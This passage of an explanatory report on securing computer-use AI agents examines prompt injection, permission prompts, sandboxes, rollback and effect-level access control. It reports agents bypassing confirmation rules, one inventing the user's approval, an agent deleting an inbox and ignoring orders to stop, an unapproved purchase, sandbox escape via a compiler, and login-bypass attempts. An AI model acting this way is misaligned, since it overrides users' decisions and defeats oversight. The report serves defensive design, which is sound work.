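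The plan also depends on the perception model to turn an instruction such as "Click Refund" into screen coordinates, a step called visual grounding. If hostile content can influence the coordinates, the click may land on another button, and the console will carry out that button's action with the owner's authority. Earlier research showed that adversarial pop-ups can make agents click on unintended targets.

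*Secure-CUA* (2026) handles each action as a separate transaction instead of planning the whole task. Before retrieving any untrusted content, the system decides what it will ask about that content and the only ways the answer may affect the action. For the lamp, it might ask whether the order has arrived and use the answer to choose between refunding and stopping, but never to set the amount. The last stage is grounding, where the system finds the button, and it has its own protection against untrusted content on the screen.

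Choosing actions one by one should make it easier to handle an unexpected screen. But an answer can be false even if the system uses it exactly as permitted, so a customer who lies about a delivery may still get a refund. *Secure-CUA* also doesn't limit what the agent's account can do, though it treats such limits as a complement. And if an agent guesses a password on its own initiative, there is no untrusted influence to block.

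SA-CUA, the system in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, hides the whole screen from the planning model by default. Fixed rules then uncover the parts known to be trustworthy, using the accessibility tree, a structured description of the screen that programs provide for tools such as screen readers. The rules are fixed because, in experiments, language models had been unreliable at labelling untrusted content. The approach presumably works less well in programs with poor accessibility trees, which are common in old office software.

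All three designs give up some of the flexibility that makes computer-use agents attractive. A planner that hasn't seen the console has to guess which screens will appear, and even a font dialog in a word processor contained effects that the manual left out. The expense claim is harder still, because a system that never changes its plan in response to content can't act on the new email that changes the task, even though the email is genuine. The planner could include a branch for such an email in advance, but then an attacker could try to forge one.

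### A low rate over many runs

Suppose a company gives a computer-use agent a thousand tasks a day, and 1% of them involve a screen with a planted instruction. The 1% is invented, since it depends on how many people want to attack the company. If $q$ is that share, $p$ is the chance that an instruction works and $n$ is the number of runs, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1 - qp)^n$$

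With $p$ at 0.07%, each run has a 0.0007% chance of a successful attack. The chance of at least one success is 0.7% over a day and about 92% over a year of 365,000 runs, in which the company should expect 2.6 successes. If $p$ were 12.8%, the rate for the stronger coding attacker with probes on, the company should expect more than one success every day.

The browser test's score of zero doesn't mean the true success rate is zero. By the 3/*n* rule for events that never occur in a test, 1,100 unsuccessful tries are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.27%. This limit assumes that the ten tries in each scenario are independent. If they tend to succeed or fail together, the test is closer to 110 observations, and the limit rises to about 2.7%.

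The formula for the company also assumes that runs are independent, and they probably aren't. All five successful attacks on Opus 5 in September's computer-use test occurred in the same scenario, out of 14. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, that would happen about once in 38,000 times (14⁴). Some scenarios are evidently much easier to exploit than others, and an attacker who finds one can reuse it.

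Clustering leaves the expected number of successes at 2.6 a year but changes when they come. The company may go several years without any and then have dozens in one morning, when a single email that works reaches every inbox its agents read.

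## Permissions for applications, approval by users and refusal by websites

A planted email can do less damage if the agent that reads it can use only a few programs. AI companies have built controls into their products that restrict which programs or websites an agent may use, and others that make it ask the user before it does something risky. Websites can also refuse agents entirely.

### One approval for each program

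In Claude Code, screen control is off until the user enables it. The user must also approve each program the first time Claude needs it in a session. The prompt names the program, lists any extra permissions Claude is requesting, such as clipboard access, and shows how many other programs will be hidden while Claude works. Approval expires when the session ends.

The approval prompt includes a warning for programs with especially broad access. For terminals and code editors, the warning is "Equivalent to shell access". For Finder, the Mac's file manager, the warning is that Claude will be able to read or write any file, and for System Settings, that it can change the system's settings. The user can still approve any of these programs.

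Even when a user approves a program, Claude may not get full control of it. Claude can look at browsers and trading platforms but can't operate them, and in terminals and code editors it can click but not type. It gets full control of all other approved programs. In Cowork, a version of Claude for office work, Anthropic also blocks some investment and cryptocurrency programs by default, and users can add other programs to a blocklist.

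Before using the screen, Claude looks for a dedicated connection to the service, such as one for Gmail or Slack. In Claude Code, it next tries a terminal command if the task suits one, then the Claude in Chrome browser extension. This order ranks tools by precision, which should prevent many misplaced clicks, but a more precise tool can also have broader permissions than mouse control.

### What an approved mail program can still do

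Suppose the shop's owner asks Claude to find a supplier's invoice in the mail program and copy the total into a spreadsheet, and approves both programs. If an email contains a planted instruction to open the accounting program and change the supplier's bank details, Claude first has to ask the owner for access to the accounting program, and the owner will probably wonder why. The check depends only on which program Claude tries to use, so it works even if the planted instruction has deceived Claude.

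The approval covers every action in the mail program. The task requires Claude to read one message, but Claude can also send messages to anyone, delete folders, or create a rule that forwards all new mail to a stranger. Unlike a list of functions, the approval can't allow reading without also allowing sending.

| Approved program | Level of control | What Claude can still do there |
|---|---|---|
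| Mail program | Full | Send, delete or forward any message |
| Finder | Full, after a warning | Read, replace or delete any of the user's files |
| Browser | View only | Read whatever page is open, including customer records |
| Code editor | Click only, after a warning | Press any button, perhaps including one that runs a script |

The click-only rule blocks the simplest way to run arbitrary code, which is to type a command into a terminal, but it probably leaves other ways open. Many code editors have a button that runs the open file, so if Claude can write a script in a program it fully controls, one click in the code editor might be enough to run it. Claude Code also has its own command-line tool, which the click-only rule doesn't cover.

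Approved programs can also affect programs that the user never approved. For example, a link in an email can open Chrome. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window but can't stop the link from opening. Opening the link can send data to whoever runs the site, even if Claude never sees the page, because the web address can contain that data.

Anthropic presents the scheme as only a partial defence. It trains Claude to avoid transferring funds, deleting files and handling sensitive data, but warns that these limits "aren't absolute". It tells users to block sensitive programs rather than rely on the limits, and advises against giving Claude access to banking programs. Users who follow this advice are much safer, but they can't use screen control for an expense claim that involves checking a bank account.

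### Permission modes in the browser

Screen control can only view a browser, so Claude would need another tool to refund the cracked lamp in the shop's web console. Claude in Chrome can click and type on web pages, and it has separate permissions. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes.

In Manual mode, Claude writes a plan that lists the websites it will use and what it intends to do there. Once the user approves the plan, Claude carries it out alone, but asks before departing from it or taking sensitive steps such as downloading a file. In Auto mode, Claude checks each action and blocks those it judges unsafe. After blocking an action, it looks for a safer way to finish or asks the user, and after repeated blocks it goes back to asking about every step. In Skip mode, Claude neither asks for approval nor automatically checks its actions.

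A user can also choose to always allow Claude's actions on a particular website. Claude will still ask before it downloads a file, enters information that may be sensitive or grants an authorisation. Apart from these exceptions, always allowing a website has the same weakness as approving a mail program. For example, an owner who always allows the shop's console lets Claude change prices as well as handle refunds.

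Some actions are off limits in every mode, including purchases and other financial transactions, creating accounts, permanently deleting files or messages, and carrying out instructions found in emails or web pages. If Claude always obeyed these rules, they would prevent most of the serious harms in the shop. They would also prevent the lamp refund, which is a financial transaction. In Skip mode, where nothing checks Claude's actions, whether it follows the rules presumably depends on its training and instructions.

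By contrast, OpenAI's guidance to developers who build their own computer-use agents bans few actions outright and sorts the risky ones by how much the user has to be involved. The user has to take over for the riskiest actions, such as the last step of changing a password. Others need the user's confirmation immediately beforehand, and some, such as uploading a file, need only permission in the original request.

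| Action | Claude in Chrome | OpenAI's guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for something | Prohibited | Confirm just before |
| Permanently deleting data | Prohibited | Confirm just before |
| Sending a message | No separate rule | Confirm just before |
| Changing permissions | Explicit permission in every mode | Confirm just before |
| Typing sensitive data | Explicit permission in every mode | Confirm first, unless the user has already approved that specific use |

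Anthropic's column describes the rules of a finished product, while OpenAI's describes advice that a developer may or may not follow. Both companies also support lists of allowed websites. Administrators can set one for Claude in Chrome, and OpenAI tells developers to block every domain and action that isn't on their list. An allow list works much like program approvals, with the same strengths and the same gap inside each approved site.

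Google's documentation for its Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model, released in October 2025, described a separate safety check that could mark an action the model proposed as needing confirmation. Google's terms required the developer's program to ask the user before carrying out such an action.

### Thirty-one dollars of eggs

A confirmation prompt helps only if it appears at the right moment and the user then makes the right decision. For an action that goes beyond the task,

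$$P(\text{blocked}) = n + td$$

where $n$ is the chance that a fixed rule blocks the action outright, $t$ is the chance that the user gets a prompt about it, and $d$ is the chance that a user who gets the prompt says no.

In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the *Washington Post*, reported that Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, had made a purchase without asking for his approval. He had asked it to find cheap eggs that he could have delivered, and it bought a dozen through the grocery service Instacart for a total of about 31 dollars. OpenAI had said that Operator would ask before completing a purchase. A vigilant user would have fared no better, because no approval prompt appeared. Operator was among the first generation of these products, so the case is poor evidence of how often current agents buy things without approval.

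Telling an agent to confirm before acting doesn't guarantee that it will. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites the case of a safety researcher who gave an open-source agent this instruction. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 also bypassed confirmation rules, and Fable 5.1 did so by inventing the user's approval. A harness could prevent invented approvals by taking the user's answer from a button the model can't press.

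The harness also has to detect when to show the button. It can easily detect when Claude tries to open a new program or website, but a click on "Submit" could send a payment or save a draft. OpenAI's guide offers text that developers can add to the agent's instructions to specify which actions need confirmation. The model then decides when its own actions are risky enough to ask about, so confirmation requests are least reliable when the model has misjudged what it is doing.

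### Supervising an agent through 18 actions

Yan's main study tested how people respond to the prompts. In August 2026, 113 American adults who didn't work in the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, a trip to the airport and tidying up afterwards. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 were overreach, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a 25-dollar airport lounge pass.

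One group had to approve or deny every action. For a second group, an AI model had reviewed the actions in advance and let eight of them run without asking. People in the third group set their own rules before the day began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically. In the table, $n$, $t$ and $d$ mean the same as in the formula.

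| Who decided when to ask | $n$ | $t$ | $d$ | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, since every action needed approval | 0% | 100% | 60% | 60% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| An AI reviewer | 0% | 100% | 54% | 54% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The user's own rules | 13% | 81% | 33% | 40% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The AI reviewer sent all seven overreach actions to the user every time, and users approved 46% of them. A better trigger couldn't have helped this group, because $t$ was already 100%.

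Surprisingly, the people who wrote their own rules did worst, mainly because they decided very little in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and "never" for only 16. Every private-information action in the study was overreach, so "never" would have blocked all of them without blocking any legitimate ones, but 23 of the 35 people in this group chose "ask". They then approved two-thirds of the overreach actions they were asked about. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, 133 had a person's explicit approval.

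Yan's comparison can't explain why this group approved so much. Its members saw prompts only for the kinds of action they had marked "ask", so they weren't deciding on the same set of actions as everybody else. Yan also recruited extra people for this group later, so not all of its members were assigned at random. The first 94 people in the analysis, whom Yan had assigned at random, gave a similar result. After correction for multiple comparisons, this group still differed reliably from the one that approved everything, but not from the AI-reviewed group.

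Approving an action that nobody asked for isn't always a mistake. A call to the airport to confirm the flight was overreach by the study's definition, but between 84% and 100% of the people asked about it approved it, perhaps because they liked the idea. It is harder to excuse the approvals in the group with its own rules, where people approved 24 of the 56 proposed actions that they had earlier said the assistant should never take. Participants in all three groups also reported a strong sense of control, so users' confidence is a bad guide to whether their supervision works.

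The study may make supervision look better or worse than it would be in practice. People may have been less careful than they would be at home, because no real money or private data was at stake. But the session took about 11 minutes, too little time for much fatigue, and each prompt described the action in plain language, with the recipient or amount, so supervision may have been easier than usual.

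A computer-use agent produces many more actions, and they are harder to read. People who approved everything spent about eight seconds on each action. At that speed, approving the 482 tool calls that Claude Opus 4.8 averaged per task on *OSWorld 2.0* would take more than an hour, and many of the prompts would be for clicks identified only by their coordinates. Few users would read them all. Describing a click's consequences requires another model, which can also be wrong. Yan used a model for the easier task of sorting named functions by their consequences, and a simulated "never" rule based on its labels missed 14% of the functions it should have stopped.

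OpenAI's advice to ask only at the point of risk is a reasonable response to fatigue. An expense claim might need only three or four prompts, and the user might read each one. But asking less often relies more on the agent's judgement about when to ask, so a designer who raises $d$ this way may lower $t$. Narrower rules avoid some of this trade-off. For example, Yan suggests letting people turn repeated approvals into a permission for one recipient, which would cover routine cases and leave the user's attention for unusual ones.

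### Amazon against Perplexity

All these controls come from the agent's maker or user. A website's owner may not want agents there at all, whatever the user has approved. Amazon has been trying for more than a year to keep one agent off its site.

The AI search company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent called the Assistant. When a user asks it to find something on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site, according to a court opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). Perplexity argued that the Assistant can't log in to an Amazon account by itself and needs the user to authorise purchases manually, as PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* reported.

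Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products had no permission to use the store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string, an identifying label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleges that it put up a technical barrier in August 2025 and that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours to get round it.

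Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 Judge Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon while the case continued. The judge found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' accounts with their permission but "without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in Digital Commerce 360, 2026). The Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended the order a week later, before it took effect.

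On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw the order out. The federal law applies to a person who accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court held that the customer was the person accessing Amazon. It wrote that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for using agents.

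In its narrow ruling, the court left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions under other laws, and added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. MLex (2026) reported that Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that site owners are best placed to guard against "rogue actions" by agents. On 10 September the court left its decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

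Amazon then turned to contract law. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint that also accuses Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). A contract claim is difficult because Amazon's terms bind its customers, and Perplexity isn't a party to them. The lower court hasn't yet decided the new claims, and no injunction currently keeps the Assistant off the site.

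Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, the evening before. Customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a message that an unauthorised agent was violating Amazon's terms. Amazon objected that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can't see passwords. Amazon also complained that agents bypass the personalised recommendations on its pages, so security isn't its only motive.

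A website's refusal could be a stronger limit than a prompt, because the site's servers can enforce it whatever the user or the model decides. But the site has to recognise the agent. Amazon's expert conceded that Perplexity's servers send no requests directly to Amazon, since everything passes through the customer's browser. The agent can therefore look to the site like a signed-in customer who is behaving unusually.

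Whether a refusal works therefore depends partly on how the agent responds to it. Anthropic prohibits Claude in Chrome from bypassing checks designed to keep bots out. OpenAI's guidance allows an agent to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs, if the user confirms first. Anthropic's models tried to get past login screens in every run of its September test, which suggests that some agents will try to get around a block rather than stop.

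Refusal also applies to a whole website rather than to particular actions. If Amazon blocks Muse, Muse can't compare lamp prices or buy a lamp there, but the block doesn't affect what it can buy from other shops.

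## Isolation and access rules enforced on effects

The shop's owner can set limits that don't depend on the agent's cooperation, as a website does when it refuses agents. An agent can't delete a file that isn't on its machine, and it can't refund $900 if the payment server rejects the request. These limits hold even if the model has misread its task, found a reason to skip a rule, or followed an instruction in a customer's email.

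### An empty computer

A sandbox gives the agent a computer with very little on it, which can be a virtual machine or a container. A container has its own files, programs and network connection but shares the core of the host computer's operating system. It therefore uses fewer resources than a virtual machine, but a flaw in the shared core can let a program in the container reach the host.

Suppose the shop's owner creates a new virtual machine for the agent, gives it an account without administrator rights and lets it connect only to the admin console. The agent still has its 17 primitive actions and can open a terminal. But the owner's documents, mailbox and saved passwords are on another machine, so the worst the agent can do locally is ruin a virtual machine that the owner can delete. The owner has shrunk the set of reachable effects, $R(s_0)$, by changing the starting state rather than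 the actions.

The agent can't refund the cracked lamp yet because it isn't signed in to anything. The good or harm it can do depends on what access the owner gives it.

| What the owner puts in the sandbox | What the agent can affect | Work it can do |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of one spreadsheet, with no network | That copy | Edit the spreadsheet |
| The owner's console login, with access to the console only | Anything the owner can do in the console | Refunds and all other console work |
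| A staff login limited to refunds of 50 dollars, with the same network access | Refunds of up to 50 dollars each | Small refunds |

If the agent uses the owner's login, the virtual machine protects the owner's PC but not the shop's prices, customer records or bank details, which are on somebody else's server. If it uses the staff login, the account's limits provide most of the protection. The virtual machine still helps by keeping the agent out of the mailbox, where it might otherwise find a login with more access.

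Restricting an agent's network access to the console doesn't stop it from sending data out if the console can email customers. Similarly, Claude Fable 5.1 read files outside its sandbox through a compiler that its tester had left accessible.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, distinguishes complete isolation from confinement. Under complete isolation, no information or control passes between compartments. Confinement lets a borrowed program use data but not release it. The agent could edit the spreadsheet offline under either restriction, but it couldn't file the expense claim, which requires sending figures from a bank account to a reimbursement portal.

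The main drawback of sandboxes for office work is that they separate the agent from the user's data and programs. Huang and colleagues point out that a cloud desktop leaves the user's PC untouched but requires the user to move data and programs to the provider's machine. A second PC is expensive and cut off from the user's real work. Running the agent on the everyday PC avoids these problems but gives up the sandbox's protection.

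Isolation must also withstand attacks by the model inside it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, compromised a hardened simulated company network in every completed run.

### Forking a live desktop

Rollback would let the agent work on the user's real desktop and undo any damage afterwards. TClone, a system by Huang and colleagues, treats a desktop somewhat like code under version control. It can fork the desktop into separate copies, return a copy to an earlier version, and commit the copy that worked.

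The whole desktop, including the software that draws the windows, runs inside a container. To fork it, TClone briefly freezes the container and records which programs are running, how they relate to each other and which files they have open. It then rebuilds the same programs in a second container. Copying all their memory would be slow, so the two containers share it, and the system makes a private copy of a piece only when one container changes it. TClone handles files similarly. The original desktop resumes almost at once, while TClone saves a permanent snapshot to disk in the background.

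TClone lets the user keep working in the original desktop while the agent works in a copy. If the agent wants to try three ways of filling in a form, TClone can fork the copy again and discard the failed attempts. At the end, it either replaces the user's desktop with the chosen copy or merges the changed files into it, and it can require a person's approval for conflicts and sensitive files.

Huang and colleagues compared TClone with KVM, which clones whole virtual machines, and CRIU, which saves and restores running Linux programs. TClone made copies up to 4.9 times faster than KVM and 3.4 times faster than CRIU. Whole tasks, including the time spent waiting for the model, ran up to 1.9 times faster than with KVM and 1.5 times faster than with CRIU. With 16 copies running at once, TClone took about 10 seconds to make a copy and CRIU took more than 50.

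Speed matters for safety because a developer is unlikely to save the desktop before every risky action if each save takes most of a minute. But these tests measured time and memory, not how often an agent caused damage, how often anyone noticed, or how much of the damage a rollback repaired.

A copy of a desktop includes the browser's signed-in sessions, so forking alone does not reduce the agent's ambient authority. TClone therefore gives each copy a security profile at creation. The profile uses two standard Linux mechanisms, seccomp to restrict which system calls the copy can make and SELinux to restrict which files and devices it can open. The agent has no part in writing its own profile, so a hijacked agent cannot write itself a permissive one.

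### Emails and payments

TClone can't roll back an email or an online payment. When it forks a desktop, it also closes connections to outside servers, and each copy must reconnect, because a server can't safely treat two copies as the same client.

Parallel copies can make outside effects worse. Suppose an agent tries a different way to refund 30 dollars for the lamp in each of three copies of the desktop, and all three attempts succeed. The customer receives 90 dollars, and discarding two of the copies doesn't recover any of the money.

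Rollback can also hide an effect that it can't undo. If the agent makes the refund, records it in a spreadsheet and then damages the spreadsheet, the owner may restore the desktop to its state before the refund. This erases the record, but the customer still has the money. An agent that relies on the spreadsheet may then pay again.

Huang and colleagues suggest restricting a copy's network access, delaying its outside actions until the commit, or asking for approval first. Delay works well for an email, which can wait in an outbox. Delaying actions is harder in a web console, where the agent often needs the server's reply before it can choose the next click. For example, the agent can't read a refund's confirmation page until the refund has gone through.

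For websites, a developer can check the agent's network requests. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, describes ceLLMate, which sandboxes browser agents this way. Any change to a website's records has to reach its server in a request, whichever buttons the agent pressed. The purpose of a request to refund order 1042 is also much clearer than that of a click at (512, 742).

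### Rules for each function of an app

*Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes CSAgent, a system that applies rules to effects more generally. CSAgent treats every command, API call and use of a button as a function of an application. Before the agent uses a function, an operating system service checks whether the rules allow it in the current context.

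The same function can need different rules depending on what the user wants. If a user asks for temporary files to be cleaned up, a deletion should go ahead only if the file is in a temporary folder and old enough. If the user asks for one particular file to go, the request must have named that file. CSAgent therefore stores rules by application, function and intent. In symbols, it allows function $f$ under intent $i$ when

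$$\text{every rule in } P_f(i) \text{ holds in the current context } c$$

where $P_f(i)$ is the policy for that function and intent, and $c$ contains facts such as the file's location and the recipient the user named. Harmless functions need no rules, and dangerous ones, such as resetting the system, always need the user's authorisation.

A language model drafts these policies before the agent runs. For commands and APIs, it reads the documentation. Apps with a GUI rarely have precise enough documentation, so the model searches their source code for event handlers, the code that runs when somebody presses a button. Another program then traces what each handler calls. When the agent later taps a point on the screen, CSAgent finds the button at those coordinates and looks up its function, which recovers much of the information that a click lacks. It then checks the policy.

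A separate model uses the user's own request to identify their intent from a fixed list, so a line planted in an email shouldn't be able to change which policy applies.

Gong and colleagues compared CSAgent with an agent whose rules a model wrote during the run. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Test | Interface | No protection | Rules written during the run | CSAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
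| AgentDojo | Functions | 47.18% | 4.82% | 1.97% |
| AgentBench | Command line | Not reported | 1.00% | 0.11% |
| AndroidWorld | GUI | Not reported | 5.09% | 1.21% |

Gong and colleagues report that CSAgent stops more than 99.36% of attacks. They calculated this from the geometric mean of three attack success rates, which the very low command-line result pulls down. The plain average is 1.1%. For GUI agents, the attack success rate was 1.21% in a test that paired users' requests with actions that didn't match them. No attacker in that test adapted to CSAgent. After one round of corrections to the policies, CSAgent blocked every attack, but fixing failures on a known set of attacks is little evidence that it would block new ones.

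CSAgent added an average delay of 6.83%, but the delay was 48% on AgentDojo and less than 5% on each of the other tests. Agents under attack on AgentDojo completed 53.75% of their tasks without protection and 35.48% with CSAgent. In the tasks set in Slack, a workplace chat program, completion fell from about 65% to 18%. Many of these tasks depended on information from online sources, which CSAgent treated as untrusted. The tests ended a task at the first failed check. In ordinary use, a user could approve the blocked action, so the loss should be smaller, but users would again have to answer approval prompts.

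Gong and colleagues prove that CSAgent never lets an unsafe operation run. For most risky functions, the proof defines a safe operation as one that satisfies its policy, so it shows that the service enforces the rules but not whether the rules are good. When a model wrote policies for the same function several times, even with its randomness set to zero, their overall similarity was only 0.76 out of 1. This inconsistency is a reason to write the rules once, in advance, so that developers can review them, and also a reason to expect gaps in the first version.

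Finding all the buttons is also difficult. CSAgent's analysis found about 1.9 times as many GUI elements as a tool that explores running apps, and 4.1 times as many as a tool that analyses code without a language model. Nobody knows how many it missed, because there is no complete list to compare against. The GUI tests also covered only Android apps whose source code was available, and the analysis would have much less information about an old reimbursement portal.

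If a function or intent is missing from the list, CSAgent asks the user or tells the agent to make another plan instead of letting the action through. It also logs these cases so that developers can improve the rules. Rashidi's survey suggests this is badly needed, because every enforcement mechanism it covers assumes an honest policy author and none deals with mistakes in writing the policy.

### Sixty routes to twelve effects

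A rule on the refund button is useless if the agent can make the same refund from a terminal. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a system to check every access to every object. This is hard to apply to an agent that can switch between a web page, a command line and an API during a task.

*Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, October 2026) presents a protocol for enforcing access rules on effects. A developer starts from the sinks, which are the places where an effect becomes permanent, such as the database that stores documents or the service that sends messages. The developer then works backwards from each sink to every entry point that can reach it and registers each route.

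Their reference list has 12 families of effects: reading, writing and deleting documents; sending and deleting messages; inviting people to channels; creating and cancelling calendar events; creating and closing support tickets; recording ledger entries; and granting access. Each family has one route through each of five interfaces, for a total of 60 routes. The interfaces are a GUI, a command line, an API, a script and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools.

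A program translates each request into a common description with ten fields, including the actor, operation, resource, recipient and quantity. If the shop adopted the protocol, pressing "Refund" and calling the refund function would both become something like "the agent refunds 30 dollars on order 1042", and the same policy would apply to both.

The system then handles the request in two stages. In the prepare stage, it checks the effect against the agent's permissions and issues a ticket. In the commit stage, it translates the request again, confirms that everything still matches the ticket, and passes the request to the sink. If a new order has pushed the list down a row and the click now lands on another customer's order, the new description won't match the ticket, so the refund won't happen.

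A ticket for the GUI doesn't work on the command line, even for the same effect, because the two routes may have different defaults. For example, the refund page might leave out shipping costs unless somebody ticks a box, while the command includes them by default. An agent that changes route has to prepare again.

The protocol also keeps a history, because two permitted actions can add up to a forbidden one. For example, an agent may have permission to read a confidential document and to send messages to outsiders. If it reads the document in a GUI and then uses the command line to attach it to a message to an outsider, the protocol treats this as disclosure and blocks the message unless the agent also has permission to disclose.

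After a successful commit, the sink returns a receipt. If the receipt is lost, the protocol reports the result as indeterminate, because the refund may have gone through. A key tied to the original request then prevents a second payment if the agent tries again after a rollback, even through another interface. This works only if the new attempt carries the same request identity.

### What the protocol guarantees

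The central condition concerns a map of all the registered routes. If $u_r$ is the entry point of route $r$ and $d_r$ is its sink, then every path $\pi$ between them must pass through at least one checkpoint:

$$\forall r,\ \forall \pi: u_r \leadsto d_r, \qquad V(\pi) \cap \text{Cut} \neq \varnothing$$

Here $V(\pi)$ is the set of points on the path and Cut is the set of checkpoints. Zhu and Wang prove that, under nine assumptions, every effect a protected sink accepts came through a registered route and was authorised when it happened, so an agent can't get a forbidden effect accepted by using another registered interface.

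Zhu and Wang ran 1,732 scenarios through two versions of their system, and all 3,464 runs ended as the protocol required. They also worked out that a guard on the GUI alone would handle 33.3% of the scenarios correctly, and that one policy shared by all interfaces would handle 83.1%. The shared policy would fail in scenarios that involved switching routes, changes between approval and action, or combinations of permitted steps. These percentages depend on how many scenarios of each kind Zhu and Wang wrote, so they don't predict failure rates in an office.

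The first of the nine assumptions is that the list of routes exactly matches what the deployed system can do. If the agent finds a route that isn't on the list, the theorem doesn't cover it. Zhu and Wang acknowledge this limit and say developers should either reduce shell and script access to a fixed set of well-defined operations or exclude it from the guarantee.

Their experiments couldn't test this assumption. The researchers damaged the route list in 24 ways, for instance by removing a route or adding a path around the checkpoint, and the system rejected all 24. But they knew the complete list because they had written it, and nobody has such a list for an ordinary desktop.

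The experiments also skipped the hardest step for a computer-use agent. The GUI requests were structured forms with all ten fields filled in, and no model looked at a screenshot or chose where to click. A real deployment would need something like CSAgent's analysis to translate a click into an effect. Zhu and Wang have kept their code and records private, so other researchers would have to rebuild the system to check these results.

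### Whether a right can leak

Suppose the shop gives the agent a limited account and wants to know in advance whether the agent could ever gain the right to change the shop's bank details. In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman asked whether an algorithm could answer such questions.

A table can represent a system's permissions. Each row is a subject, such as a running program, and each column is an object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. Commands can change the table, for example by letting a file's owner give someone else the right to read it. A command first checks for certain rights, then carries out a few basic operations, which can add or remove a right, or create or destroy a subject or object.

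If $Q_0$ is the starting table, a right $r$ can leak when

$$Q_0 \vdash^{*} Q \quad \text{and some command run on } Q \text{ enters } r \text{ into a cell that lacked it}$$

where $\vdash^{*}$ means that some sequence of commands leads from one table to the other. Like the definition of reachable effects, this asks what could happen under some sequence of steps, however unlikely.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every such system. Their proof uses permissions to build a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer with an endless tape. Each square of the tape is a subject, and its symbol is a right that the subject holds over itself. Ownership links each square to the next. Commands imitate the machine's moves, creating a new subject whenever the machine needs more tape. A particular right appears in the table only if the machine reaches its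 final state, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a Turing machine will do that.

In some restricted systems, an algorithm can decide whether a leak is possible. If every command performs only one basic operation, the shortest sequence of commands that causes a leak has a limited length, so an algorithm can try every sequence up to that length. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected an error in the 1976 analysis of how hard this case is. Harrison and colleagues considered such systems too simple to be realistic. O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results* notes that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system in 1976 for which the question can be decided in time proportional to the system's size.

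The theorem rules out a single method that works for every system, but a particular desktop might still be proved safe. Harrison and colleagues say that it may be possible to settle individual cases. A real computer also has finite storage, which makes the question decidable in principle.

Finite doesn't mean easy, however. With 10 programs, 100 files and 4 kinds of right, the table has 10 rows and 110 columns, because programs can hold rights over each other too. That gives 4,400 yes-or-no entries and

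$$2^{4400} \approx 10^{1324}$$

possible tables. Harrison and colleagues proved that even without commands for creating anything, the general problem is among the hardest that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Clever methods can avoid checking every table in many cases, but nobody should count on them for an arbitrary desktop.

The analysis doesn't help with an agent in the owner's session. Harrison and colleagues recommend removing trusted subjects from the table before asking whether a right can leak, because an owner can always give rights away and the answer would otherwise always be yes. The shop can't remove the owner here, because the agent acts as the owner and can already create staff accounts and API keys.

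If the agent has its own account and no command within its reach can grant rights or create accounts, its rights can't grow, whatever it clicks. This is a good reason to keep a refund agent away from the console's staff, API and settings pages, even if it would rarely open them.

A proof that no right can leak wouldn't limit how the agent uses the rights it already has. For example, an agent with permission to email customers can send all of them the wrong message without gaining any new right.

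The undecidability result also matters less for a checkpoint like CSAgent than for somebody certifying a system in advance, because CSAgent only has to decide whether to allow the next action, not predict every future sequence. It does need an accurate description of that action's effect, which is difficult to get if the action is running a script. The operating system can check each file the script opens, but when the script contacts the shop's console over an encrypted connection, the operating system may detect only that it sent some data. A refund can be identified on the console's server instead.

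### Listing effects and losing generality

The shop might allow its refund agent only three effects: looking up an order, refunding up to 30 dollars on the order in the complaint, and replying to that customer. If checkpoints cover every route and reject everything else, the agent still looks at a screen and moves a mouse, but it can have no more effects than an agent limited to three functions.

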